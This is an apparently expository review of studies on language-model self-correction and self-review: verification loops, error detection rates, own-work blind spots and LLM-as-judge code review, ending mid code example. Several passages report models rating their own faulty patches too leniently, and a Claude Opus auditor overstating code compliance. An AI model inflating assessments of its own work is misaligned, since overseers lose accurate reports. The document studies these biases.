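An answer key has a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero, so scores in the middle column cannot fall below the first answer's score. They can also rise without any skill from the model. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. Ruling out each rejected option and guessing among the rest, up to twice, would correct half of GPT-3.5's wrong answers and bring its score to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

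Without the answer key, accuracy did not rise for any combination of model, question set and review prompt. Some of the losses are too small to mean much. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 90.0%, a difference of three questions out of 200. Other losses are large. The accuracy of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

Two GPT-3.5 transcripts show that a review can correct an answer or make it wrong. In one, the model had to calculate the cost of $2 gift bags for 16 invited guests, a quarter of whom would not come. It subtracted the absent quarter twice and got $18, then noticed the error on review and corrected the total to $24. In the other, it correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When the user told it to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake that wasn't there and ended with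 a wrong total. Across GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones.

Telling a model to find problems in its answer implies that there are some, which may explain part of the large drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options are designed to look plausible. The wording is not the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell when Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 a neutral prompt stating that the answer might be correct or incorrect.

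### Why the two results are compatible

On maths problems, both groups found that the models could not tell their wrong answers from their right ones. With Self-Refine's prompts, the models flagged hardly any answers as wrong, so hardly any changed. With the prompts that Huang and colleagues took from earlier work, the models flagged more answers, many of them right, and accuracy fell, as the one-round formula predicts when most first answers are right. Both groups also found that the loop helped when the verdict came from outside the model.

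Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation for the results on the task of including 20 to 30 concepts. The original first prompt did not clearly say that every concept had to appear, while the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. In their rerun with GPT-3.5, the loop raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts, the first drafts covered 81.8%, and the loop then lowered coverage to 75.1%. Much of the apparent benefit of self-critique on this task therefore came from an instruction that the first prompt had not stated clearly. Huang and colleagues did not rerun the dialogue or sentiment tasks, so their finding does not refute those results.

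They also compared methods that use the same number of model responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's GSM8K answers for two rounds, using nine responses per question, and reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote over nine separate answers, with no criticism, reached 88.2%.

### Puzzles with a mechanical verifier

School maths problems are a poor test of error detection because strong models get few of them wrong, and multiple-choice questions can reward a model just for changing its answer. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, avoided both weaknesses by using puzzles with many possible answers and a program that checks each answer exactly. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points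 of a network so that no two linked points match. The other two tasks were Blocks World and a version of it disguised by renaming the objects and actions.

GPT-4 attempted 100 instances of each puzzle. In the self-critique condition, it judged its own proposal and, if it found fault, tried again with all the earlier attempts and criticisms in its context, for up to 15 rounds. In the comparison shown here, the checking program judged each proposal instead, and its feedback was only whether the proposal was right.

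| Puzzle | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound verifier | GPT-4's detection rate | GPT-4's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 89.6% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 93.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocks World | 40% | 55% | 60% | 81.4% | 15.5% |
| Disguised Blocks World | 4% | 0% | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 flagged 93.5% of the wrong colourings as wrong, but also 95.8% of the right ones, so its flags were no use for telling them apart. Its verdicts were correct 72.4% of the time, but 382 of the 500 colourings were wrong, so a program that rejected everything would have been correct 76.4% of the time. In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 discarded almost every right colouring it produced and usually ended with a later, worse one when the rounds ran out.

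In Blocks World, by contrast, the verdicts were informative, and self-critique raised accuracy from 40% to 55%. Renaming the objects raised the false-alarm rate from 15.5% to 97.1%. This result fits Kambhampati's argument that the model relies on familiar text, and extends it from making plans to checking them.

The Game of 24 is harder to explain, because the verdicts were informative and the loop still failed. If every retry had been a fresh attempt with a 5% chance of success, these two rates imply that about 29% of the accepted answers would have been right, but the loop scored 3%. Part of the gap may come from the choice of puzzles. Stechly and colleagues measured verification on puzzles 1 to 1,000 of a list ordered by how long people take to solve them, but ran the loop only on puzzles 901 to 1,000. GPT-4 also tended to suggest wrong answers in its criticisms, and it sometimes rejected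 an expression after correctly calculating that it equals 24. Given only expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but marked 79.1% as correct.

Stechly and colleagues then removed the criticism. They asked GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times, with no record of earlier attempts, until the sound verifier accepted an answer. This solved 28% of the Game of 24 instances, 40% of the colourings, 68% of the Blocks World problems and 9% of the disguised Blocks World problems. In every task except Game of 24, the result was close to or better than that of the loop with yes-or-no feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from many guesses and a reliable verifier, and they find very little difference between levels of feedback. Blocks World is a clear exception, with 87% accuracy when the model was told the first step that failed and 60% when it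 was told only that the plan was wrong.

### The conditions for success

By 2024, published papers disagreed about whether language models can correct their own answers, and one was titled *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024). In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published experiments to explain the disagreement. They found that many experiments with favourable results used information that a real user would not have, such as the answer key, or got the first answers with prompts that the experimenters could easily have improved.

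Setting those aside, they found no major study in which a model improved its answers to general tasks using only criticism that it had been prompted to write. They identify three situations in which correction does work:

- Reliable feedback comes from outside, for instance from running the code.
- Developers have trained the model to criticise or revise, in most of the studies they reviewed with more than 100,000 examples.
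- The task makes checking much easier than answering.

A list of politicians born in New York is a good example of an answer that is easy to check. The model has to recall many people at once to write the list, but it can then check each person's birthplace separately. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) does this by turning an answer into a series of small questions. A programmer can similarly ask the model about one input or one requirement at a time rather than whether the whole program is right.

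Kamoi and colleagues also expected self-correction to work well on the Game of 24 and on including a list of given words, because anyone can check the result. In the experiments described above, however, GPT-4 rejected a fifth of its correct Game of 24 answers, and self-correction led to fewer of the given words being included once the first prompt was clear. A language model can be unreliable at a check that is trivial for a short program, so the third condition should depend on how well the model itself can check the answer.

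The survey recommends that researchers measure error detection directly, and not only the score after revision. This recommendation deserves more attention than it has had, because readers cannot tell from the score alone whether a self-critique loop found errors or benefited from extra attempts.

### Results by type of method

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares 11 correction methods on roughly 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over several models, with the baseline score in the heading. MATH consists of competition math problems, GPQA of graduate-level science questions, and HumanEval of short programming tasks graded by HumanEval's own tests.

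| Method | Source of feedback | GSM8K (86.5%) | MATH (75.1%) | GPQA (18.6%) | HumanEval (72.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt only | None | +5.5 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| RCI | The model | +0.5 | −0.2 | +1.4 | −5.3 |
| CoVe | The model | +5.8 | +4.2 | +18.9 | +4.3 |
| Self-Refine | The model | +5.3 | +6.7 | +22.1 | not given |
| Reflexion without tools | The model | −18.8 | −10.1 | +0.7 | not given |
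| Reflexion with tools | Outside sources | +3.4 | +6.2 | +8.3 | not given |
| RARR | Outside sources | +2.5 | +7.7 | +18.3 | +4.6 |
| RATT | Outside sources | +1.6 | +5.6 | +7.3 | +0.7 |

Methods that consult outside sources, such as a search engine, gave steadier results than methods that rely on the model alone. The most direct comparison comes from Tie and colleagues, who ran Reflexion both ways. It gained 3.4 points on GSM8K with its tools and lost 18.8 without them. Tools did not always help, however, and CRITIC, which also uses them, lost 9 points on GSM8K. By the standard of Kamoi and colleagues, a gain from a search engine does not show that the model corrected itself if the first answer could have used the same search engine.

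These results favour self-critique more than those of Huang and colleagues do. Self-Refine raised the GSM8K score by 5.3 points, but just asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it by 5.5, so such reasoning could explain the gain. It can't explain the gain on MATH, where the step-by-step prompt lowered the score and Self-Refine raised it by 6.7 points. The MATH result is evidence that self-critique helps on hard problems, but the comparison includes no majority vote with the same number of calls, so extra attempts might account for some of the gain.

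The very large gains on GPQA are less persuasive. Its questions normally come with four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the baseline was only 18.6%. Unless Tie and colleagues withheld the options, something other than a lack of knowledge probably lowered the baseline, such as an answer format that the scoring did not recognise. A second pass could fix that without finding any reasoning errors.

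Tie and colleagues also tested models trained for correction, which generally did worse than the prompting methods, perhaps because the models were smaller. Chaining several methods raised accuracy further but took more computation.

### Finding the step that went wrong

In most of these loops, the model judges its answer as a whole. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested whether a model can locate its mistake. They told eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, to write each solution in steps and end every step with a marker. If the answer was wrong, the model reread the numbered steps and named the first one it judged faulty. Software then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from what was left. For comparison, the same models wrote ordinary unbroken reasoning and quoted the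 passage where they judged that it went wrong.

Samanta and colleagues scored these attempts by having three stronger models look for the first error in each solution. The three agreed on the exact step only 51% of the time, so the reference is rough, but both conditions used the same one. With numbered steps, 60–80% of the cuts left an error-free beginning, compared with 30–45% for unbroken text, where models tended to point to a passage after the real mistake. An error-free beginning made the next attempt two to four times as likely to succeed.

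Numbered steps probably help because they turn a vague question into a choice from a short list, and because each step is a complete claim that the model can check separately. Larger models benefited more. When an answer key identified the wrong answers, the method improved on ordinary reasoning by 20–40%. Part of that gain came from writing in steps, before any correction.

Without the answer key, the model had to decide for itself which answers needed correcting. Samanta and colleagues tried a single verdict and three ways of combining nine:

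| The loop continues if | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single verdict is "wrong" | 68.3% | 33.1% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine verdicts is "wrong" | 94.6% | 69.1% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine verdicts are "wrong" | 70.2% | 30.1% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine verdicts are "wrong" | 34.7% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

All four checks are informative, since each flags wrong answers far more often than right ones. But taking the majority of nine verdicts is hardly better than using a single verdict, as we would expect if the model repeats the same misjudgments. Making the rule stricter or looser reduces either missed errors or false alarms but increases the other.

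The last two columns are shares of different groups, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the net change in accuracy. With a single verdict and 100 answers, of which 50 are right, the loop makes about five right answers wrong and corrects about three wrong ones. If only 30 are right, it makes about three wrong and corrects about four. The loop lowers accuracy when more than about 36% of the initial answers are right.

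Repeating the check made the results worse. Among answers that left the loop in later rounds, the models had flagged a larger share of the wrong ones but preserved a much smaller share of the right ones. Selection probably explains some of this, because right answers that the model accepts leave the loop at the first check. The right answers that remain are the ones it misjudges, and each further round gives it another chance to replace them. Overall verification accuracy did not show the change in these shares, since it stayed between 60% and 80% for most models.

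Samanta and colleagues turned the loss into a gain by restoring the first answer when the model judged an answer wrong but could not find a faulty step, or when it used up all its rounds without accepting anything. In these cases the loop had spoiled 51% and 77% of the initially right answers, respectively. If the model accepted its revision, they kept it. With this rule the method beat Self-Refine and CoVe on every model except the smallest. This suggests a sensible policy of disregarding complaints without a location when a model reviews code. Samanta and colleagues admit that they can't say whether the method corrects errors or just resamples in a better place.

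### Coding constraints that models state and then break

Programmers often tell a model how to write code as well as what the code should do, for example by forbidding a particular library. Such constraints ought to suit self-critique, because a reviewer can check them one by one without running anything. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models 12 programming tasks with six constraints each. In each of the main experiment's 247 complete runs, models planned the work, wrote the code and audited it. A separate program then searched the code for patterns that showed whether it met each constraint.

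Models met 99.8% of the ordinary constraints and 90.5% of those that required them to depart from their usual practice. Most of the violations came from two web-interface tasks. One required a styling system called CSS Modules, which the code didn't use in 17 of 21 runs. The other prohibited styles written directly into the page elements, but the code included them in 19 of 21 runs. In a follow-up experiment, Tang banned the Python library urllib. None of the nine programs used it to fetch web pages, but all of them used one of its functions to split web addresses into parts.

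Tang describes a gap between understanding and execution, in which a model states a constraint correctly in its plan or review but the code violates it. A second look should catch this kind of error, because the model has not misread the constraint. The audits caught some of these errors but not all. When Anthropic's Claude Opus was the auditor, it reported that the code met 96.3% of the constraints, while the rule-based program found 95.0%. Where the two disagreed, Opus was more lenient 29 times and stricter 11 times.

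The direction of the bias is clear, but 1.3 points is a modest overstatement for a finding that Tang's abstract calls systematic. The bias looks larger as a share of the violations, since the audits reported about a quarter fewer than the program did. Tang excluded all 18 files from the model DeepSeek because a platform fault had made them identical, whatever the task, which produced a much larger but spurious gap.

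The rule-based program also made mistakes. It first reported 73 violations, but correcting its rules reduced the number to 47, so more than a third of its original flags were false alarms. One bug made it flag forbidden words in comments. An external check can be wrong, but a person can read its rules, find the fault and rescore every file.

### Which findings extend to newer models

Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023, and Stechly and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat such results as findings about particular models, prompts and tasks, not as proof that language models can never correct themselves. That reading is right, especially now that developers train models to check their work before they answer.

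Samanta and colleagues reproduced two of the older findings in experiments that included OpenAI's open reasoning models GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. Models improved considerably when an answer key identified their wrong answers. Without an answer key, the unprotected self-critique loop harmed most models' results because they flagged right answers as wrong.

Self-critique has not consistently lowered accuracy. Tie and colleagues found that the model-only methods left DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, close to its baseline on most tasks and considerably improved QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, on most question sets. Neither model's accuracy collapsed as GPT-3.5's did on CommonSenseQA.

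None of these studies uses the frontier reasoning models of 2026 to repeat Huang and colleagues' comparison or Stechly and colleagues' measurement of detection and false alarms on puzzles. Samanta and colleagues leave larger frontier models to future work, and Tang's audits with Opus cover only compliance with coding constraints. We therefore don't know whether the old error rates apply to the newer models, so they can't be used as estimates. Repeating the experiments would also require harder questions, because GPT-4 already answered 95.5% of its 200 GSM8K problems correctly, leaving only nine wrong answers for estimating a detection rate.

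## Experiments that keep the error and change its apparent author

An author who reviews her own code may miss an error because she still holds the mistaken belief that led to it, and she may also be inclined to defend her work. These two causes are hard to separate in a person. An experimenter can separate them in a language model, because a model in a new conversation has the same training but no memory of writing anything. The experimenter can show the same faulty work to the same model twice, once as its own output and once as somebody else's. If the model objects only when the work is presented as somebody else's, a lack of knowledge can't explain why it accepted the same work when presented as its own.

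### The same error in two places

A chat model reads a conversation as one text, with markers that show which passages come from the user and which from the model. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used these markers to change the apparent author of an error. In one condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong solution, and the model replied. In the other, the user's message contained only the question. Tsui placed the same wrong solution at the start of the model's turn, and the model continued as if it had written the solution itself.

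The errors came from three sets of questions:

- 286 trivial questions with obviously wrong answers, such as 3 for 1 + 1.
- 1,313 school maths problems from GSM8K, where GPT-4.1 had written one mistake into a solution and carried it through to a wrong answer.
- 448 harder maths problems, with mistakes that language models had really made.

A model succeeded if it ended with the right answer. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

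1 − (success rate with the error in the model's turn) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot is zero if a model corrects errors in its own turn as often as errors in the user's message, and 100% if it never corrects errors in its own turn. Each cell in the table gives the success rate for errors in the user's message, followed by the rate for the same errors in the model's turn.

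| Model | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths | Average blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.7% / 42.7% | 97.4% / 65.5% | 87.7% / 57.6% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82.2% / 69.2% | 88.4% / 32.8% | 38.2% / 8.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% / 13.6% | 65.2% / 1.9% | 18.1% / 2.0% | 89.6% |
| Mean of 14 open models | 91.0% / 49.9% | 88.1% / 18.3% | 62.0% / 20.0% | 64.5% |

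Claude Sonnet 4 plainly knew the answers to the trivial errors, since it corrected nearly all of them in the user's message, but it corrected fewer than half of the same errors in its own turn. The open models, none of which reasoned at length before answering, differed widely. In its own turn, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial errors, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected one of the 286. The blind-spot ratio can make a modest difference look large. Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot of 89% on the harder maths reflects a drop in its correction rate from 18.1% in the user's message to 2.0% in its own turn.

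The two conditions differ in more than apparent authorship. A model has to reply to a user's message, but when its own turn already contains "The answer is 3", it can stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the author's role from the position of the text, and limits the claim to "conversational role". Because neither condition includes a request to check for errors, the blind spot measures how often a model starts to correct itself unprompted, rather than how well it reviews its work on request.

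### Errors the models made themselves

Inserted errors are convenient because the experimenter knows that the model can often correct them, but they may differ from the model's own errors, which are more likely to involve knowledge it lacks. Tsui therefore collected errors that three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) had made and left uncorrected, then presented each model with its own errors in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the questions.

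Llama-3.1-8B shows the contrast most clearly. When the error was in the user's message, it corrected 65.2% of the mistakes inserted into school maths problems but only 9.9% of 274 mistakes it had made itself. The difficulty of the questions explains part of this difference, because the model's own mistakes came from a collection that includes olympiad problems. Excluding the two hardest sets of questions raised the correction rate for its own mistakes to only 12.4%.

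Tsui treats these rates as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. That is fair, but the change of apparent author may not have produced the corrections. The model had already missed every error in the sample once, so any second attempt might have corrected a few. On these hard questions, the small models left about 90% of the errors uncorrected even when the errors seemed to be the user's.

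### Forcing the word "Wait"

If a model knows enough to correct an error but does not start to, a small push might be enough. Tsui added a single word after the wrong solution in the model's turn and let the model continue from there. These are the average success rates of the 14 open models:

| Text after the error | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
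| "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to correct many of the mistakes. It keeps the model from stopping, and a correction often follows "wait" in text.

However, every solution in Self-Correction Bench is wrong, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a forced "Wait" makes a model change a right answer to a wrong one. In ordinary use, a programmer who adds the word to every answer adds it to right answers too. GPT-3.5 changed many right answers to wrong ones when Huang and colleagues told it to look for problems, and "Wait" may also suggest that the answer contains a problem. The results therefore show that models can correct errors when prompted, but not that the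 prompt is a useful check.

Tsui also changed the apparent author without altering the text. As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. Tsui calculated how much these numbers differed, on average, when the error was in the model's turn rather than in the user's message. When Tsui subtracted a multiple of that difference while Llama-3.1-8B read an error in its own turn, the model's success rate on school maths rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size left the rate at 1.9%. Conversational role therefore has a causal effect on correction, at least in the two small models Tsui examined. The word "Wait" hardly moved the numbers in this direction, so it probably works in some other way.

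Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots, and several of them most often began their continuation with "Wait" without being prompted. With a forced "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 averaged a 90.2% success rate, close to the 90.8% of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. The 64.5% figure therefore describes models that answer immediately and should not be applied to the reasoning models that developers now release.

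### Rating patches for real repository issues

A model that can start a correction unprompted may still be lenient when asked to judge its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked for a verdict in every condition, so the model could not stop without giving one. They included both correct and incorrect work.

The tasks came from SWE-Bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software projects. Khullar and colleagues chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong solutions would be common. A model received the report and the relevant files and wrote a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code. The project's tests then decided whether the patch was right. Separately, the model rated the patch's correctness on a scale up to 10, in one of three positions:

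- In a fresh context, a user's message presented the patch without saying who had written it.
- In the previous-turn format, the patch stood in the model's earlier turn, and the user asked for a rating as a follow-up.
- In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and the rating in one reply.

Khullar and colleagues use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to summarise how well the ratings separated passing from failing patches. A programmer who uses the ratings has to choose a threshold and flag every patch rated below it. A higher threshold catches more wrong patches but also flags more right ones. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it summarises performance across all thresholds in a single number.

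The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three right patches receive 9, 8 and 6, and three wrong ones receive 7, 3 and 2. Of the nine possible pairs of a right and a wrong patch, only the one rated 6 and 7 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random ratings give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

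| Where the model saw its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order | Wrong patches caught at 5% false alarms (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 95% |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 | 63% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 | 54% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes the ratings of right and wrong patches follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real ratings. It shows that a drop from 0.99 to 0.89 can matter a great deal to someone who tolerates few false alarms.

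The models raised their ratings of wrong patches more than those of right ones, so the ratings separated the two less well. If a model had instead added one point to its rating of every patch it wrote, the order of the patches would have stayed the same, and a programmer could have corrected for the increase by moving the threshold.

An AUROC of 0.99 is remarkably high for a model that reads patches without running them, and it comes from one set of tasks. The paper also identifies the model that rated its own patches as GPT-5 in a figure caption but as Claude Sonnet 4 in the text. The comparison between the three positions is more informative than the exact values.

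### Actual and stated authorship

Khullar and colleagues repeated the comparison with patches that a different model had written, but presented them in the conversation as the rating model's own work. The AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. Across ten models, correctness ratings were inflated mainly when the rating model had actually written the patch. Khullar and colleagues infer that a model recognises its own work in some way.

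This seems to conflict with Tsui, whose models passed over errors that other models had written. The difference is probably due to the request. Tsui's models could continue without checking anything, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked directly about the patch. Much of Tsui's blind spot likely occurs because models don't start checking, and leniency towards their own work is likely a separate, smaller effect that persists after they start.

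The result also suggests that a convenient way to test a self-review feature, inserting a fixed set of patches with known faults into the model's turn, can overestimate how well the feature works. A developer who did this here would have measured an AUROC of 0.99 but got about 0.9 in use, when the model reviewed patches it had just written.

Simply telling a model who wrote the code had little effect. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate the security risk of a patch in a fresh context, and told them that they had written it, that another model had, or nothing about its author. Each model's average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. This experiment did not measure judgements of correctness, but a separate one that did had a similar result. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave models pairs of code samples or tests, one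 right and one wrong, and asked which was better. Labelling one of the pair as the work of the judge's "own model family" changed the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, by only 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points, and did not consistently favour the labelled answer.

The same model did respond to other labels. When Zhao and colleagues described one of two code repairs as a refined revision, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 84.0% if that repair was the right one, and fell from 79.8% to 67.5% if it was the wrong one. A user who writes "another programmer wrote this" under the model's last reply should therefore not expect an unbiased review. Unlike moving the code to a new conversation, this adds a claim but leaves the earlier exchange for the model to read.

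More thinking time isn't a dependable substitute either. Khullar and colleagues varied how many reasoning tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use before it rated security risk, and the bias did not consistently shrink. This may not hold for correctness ratings, where extra reasoning might uncover a specific bug. So far, the direct evidence supports fresh context rather than longer reasoning.

Programmers have practical reasons to prefer the follow-up question. It takes less computation because the system can reuse work from the existing conversation, and they don't have to copy the code anywhere. A fresh reviewer needs the request and the relevant files, or it may judge the code without information about its purpose.

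The new conversation should leave out the author's assurances. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find security faults in C and C++ functions, with notes that appeared to come from an analysis program. Where a note falsely indicated that a safety check was present, detection of real faults fell by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes on the same operations. Notes that falsely indicated a missing check never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. A summary such as "all edge cases handled", pasted in with the code, might mislead a fresh reviewer in the same way as a false note that a check is present.

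Liu and Gao had a model verify each note in a separate call, then showed it which notes had failed. Its accuracy under the false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant.

### Own-code bias measured against test results

Another way to look for leniency is to have several models judge one another's programs and compare their verdicts with test results. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models write Java and Python functions for the same problems. Every model then judged every function, including its own and those written by people, using the code and a description of the task. The researchers had already discarded problems whose tests a dummy function could pass, since passing such tests would have been poor evidence that a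 function was correct.

Their measure of bias subtracts the share of functions that pass the tests from the share that the judge calls correct. GPT-4-turbo scored +0.41 on its own Java functions, so it approved far more of them than passed. On functions by the other models, it scored between +0.19 and +0.35. GPT-3.5-turbo scored about the same on its own functions (+0.13) as on those of CodeLlama 7B (+0.14). Of the eight models, only GPT-4-turbo approved its own code significantly more often than other models' code, and Crupi and colleagues class the size of that effect as negligible.

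This comparison is less controlled than those of Tsui and of Khullar and colleagues, because a model's own functions differ from other models' functions in more than authorship. For example, GPT-4-turbo's wrong functions may be harder for any judge to recognise. Even so, the finding fits the experiments on patches, because Crupi and colleagues presented each function to its judge in a separate prompt, and Khullar and colleagues' models also rated their own patches well in that condition.

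Freedom from own-code bias did not make the judges good. GPT-4-turbo was the best of the eight, and its overall rates were these:

| Language | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 50% | 28% |
| Python | 65% | 54% |

The model's verdicts were somewhat informative in Java and barely informative in Python. In both languages, it made most of these errors on code written by other models or people, so leniency towards its own work can't be the main cause.

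All eight models judged human-written code more harshly than model-written code. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, although all of them had passed their tests. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model than code by other models. Selection may explain some of the difference, because the human functions cover every problem, while the models' passing functions probably come mostly from the easier ones. If models do share a preference for model-written code, using a reviewer model from another company would not remove it.

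### What a different reviewer adds

A model from another family has different training data and was not the author, so it might find faults that the original model misses even in a fresh context. In Khullar and colleagues' cross-ratings, the inflated ratings were much weaker or absent when the judge and the author were different models. But the original model did equally well in a fresh context, and with an AUROC of 0.99 there was almost no room for another family to do better.

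Whether the second model catches different faults depends on how often the two models make the same mistake, which neither study measured. Khullar and colleagues measured changes in ratings, and Crupi and colleagues compared each judge with the tests but not with the other judges. All eight judges in the Crupi study assessed the same functions, so its data could be used to count the wrong functions that every judge approved.

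The shared-error limit applies to different models as well as to repeated checks by one model. Two reviewers with GPT-4-turbo's Java rates would together catch 50% of the wrong functions if they missed exactly the same ones. If their errors were independent, they would catch 75%, but false alarms would rise from 28% to 48%. These experiments don't show how much different models' errors actually overlap.

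A different reviewer also has to be competent. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B flagged 21% of the wrong Java functions and 18% of the right ones, so its objections were nearly useless to an author from any other model family. A capable model in a fresh context would be a better reviewer than a weak model from another family.

Planted bugs are a poor guide to how well a model reviews code. Crupi and colleagues took functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had correctly approved and made a small random change to each one. Both models rejected at least 88% of the altered versions. GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python, but it caught only 65% of the Python functions that were wrong without a planted bug. When the researchers instead rewrote the functions without changing their behavior, GPT-4-turbo still rejected 21% of the Java rewrites and 36% of the Python ones. So some of its apparent skill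 at finding planted bugs was a tendency to object to altered code.

In a hand-examined sample of wrong functions that the eight models had approved, 37% of the misjudgments came from a bug visible in the code, such as a missing check that the description required. A model from another family might detect such a bug. In 32% of cases, the judge had no information about other code that the function needed, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. A second model with the same incomplete description would lack the same information.

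### Leniency and shared ignorance

A self-review can miss a fault for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The model may be too lenient, giving its own `is_leap` function a rating of 9 even though the function treats 1900 as a leap year and the model knows it wasn't one. Or the model may lack the knowledge it needed to write the code correctly, in which case even a strict review will miss the fault.

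| Why the review missed the fault | Same model in a fresh context | Capable model from another family | Expected results from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is lenient towards its own work | Helps | Helps | Help |
| The model never learned the relevant fact | Does not help | Helps if that model learned it | Help |
| The request leads both models to the same misreading | Does not help | Does not help | Help |

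Fresh context is the easiest of these remedies to apply, so it makes sense to try it first. It can also help show why a model missed an error. An experimenter can collect wrong programs that a model approved in its own conversation, mix them with correct ones, and submit them all to the same model in new conversations. If the model now catches a fault, it was probably being lenient before, provided that it doesn't reject the correct programs just as often. If it still misses a fault after several attempts, it more likely lacks the knowledge to find it, and another round of self-review would be a waste of time.

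If the model never learned a fact, the reviewer needs another source for it. A second model may have learned it, but a person with experience of the subject or a reference table is more reliable. Running the code helps if the expected value also comes from such a source. Tests that a model writes after seeing its own faulty code are especially prone to repeating the code's errors.

A misread request is harder to notice, because two models that misread it the same way will approve each other's code. If they counted the days of the hotel stay differently, their disagreement would reveal the ambiguity, but somebody would still have to ask the hotel which count it wanted.

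## Experiments with tests that models write for their own code

Running a model's test shows what the code does, but the expected result still comes from the model and may contain the same mistake as the code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much less effective tests are when mistakes carry over from the code. Tests that models wrote from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults in a set of faulty programs, compared with about 14% for tests they wrote after the faulty code.

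### Collecting faulty programs

Crupi and colleagues showed with altered functions that planted bugs are a poor guide to how well models find real ones. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore studied mistakes that the models made themselves. They used three sets of Python tasks, in which each task has a description, a correct reference program and reference tests. HumanEval+ has 164 tasks, MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) has 974, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 harder ones that draw on 139 software libraries. Five models wrote ten solutions to every task, and the researchers ran each solution against the reference tests.

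They kept only programs that ran without crashing and gave at least one wrong output. To remove the easier faults, they dropped programs that failed more than half of their reference tests. If several faulty programs for one task remained, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. A program that fails 2 of 100 reference tests is hard to catch because few inputs reveal the fault, and a tester has to choose one of those inputs and also know the correct output for it.

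Each model wrote its tests in a simple loop that repaired a test file only if it would not compile. Many other test generators produce regression tests, which record a program's current behaviour so that programmers notice if it changes later. Such tests treat that behaviour as correct, so they cannot expose faults the program already has.

### A misread boundary and a green result

Suppose a shop charges 5 euros for postage but nothing for orders of 50 euros or more. A model misreads "50 euros or more" as "more than 50 euros" and writes this function:

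```python
def postage(total):
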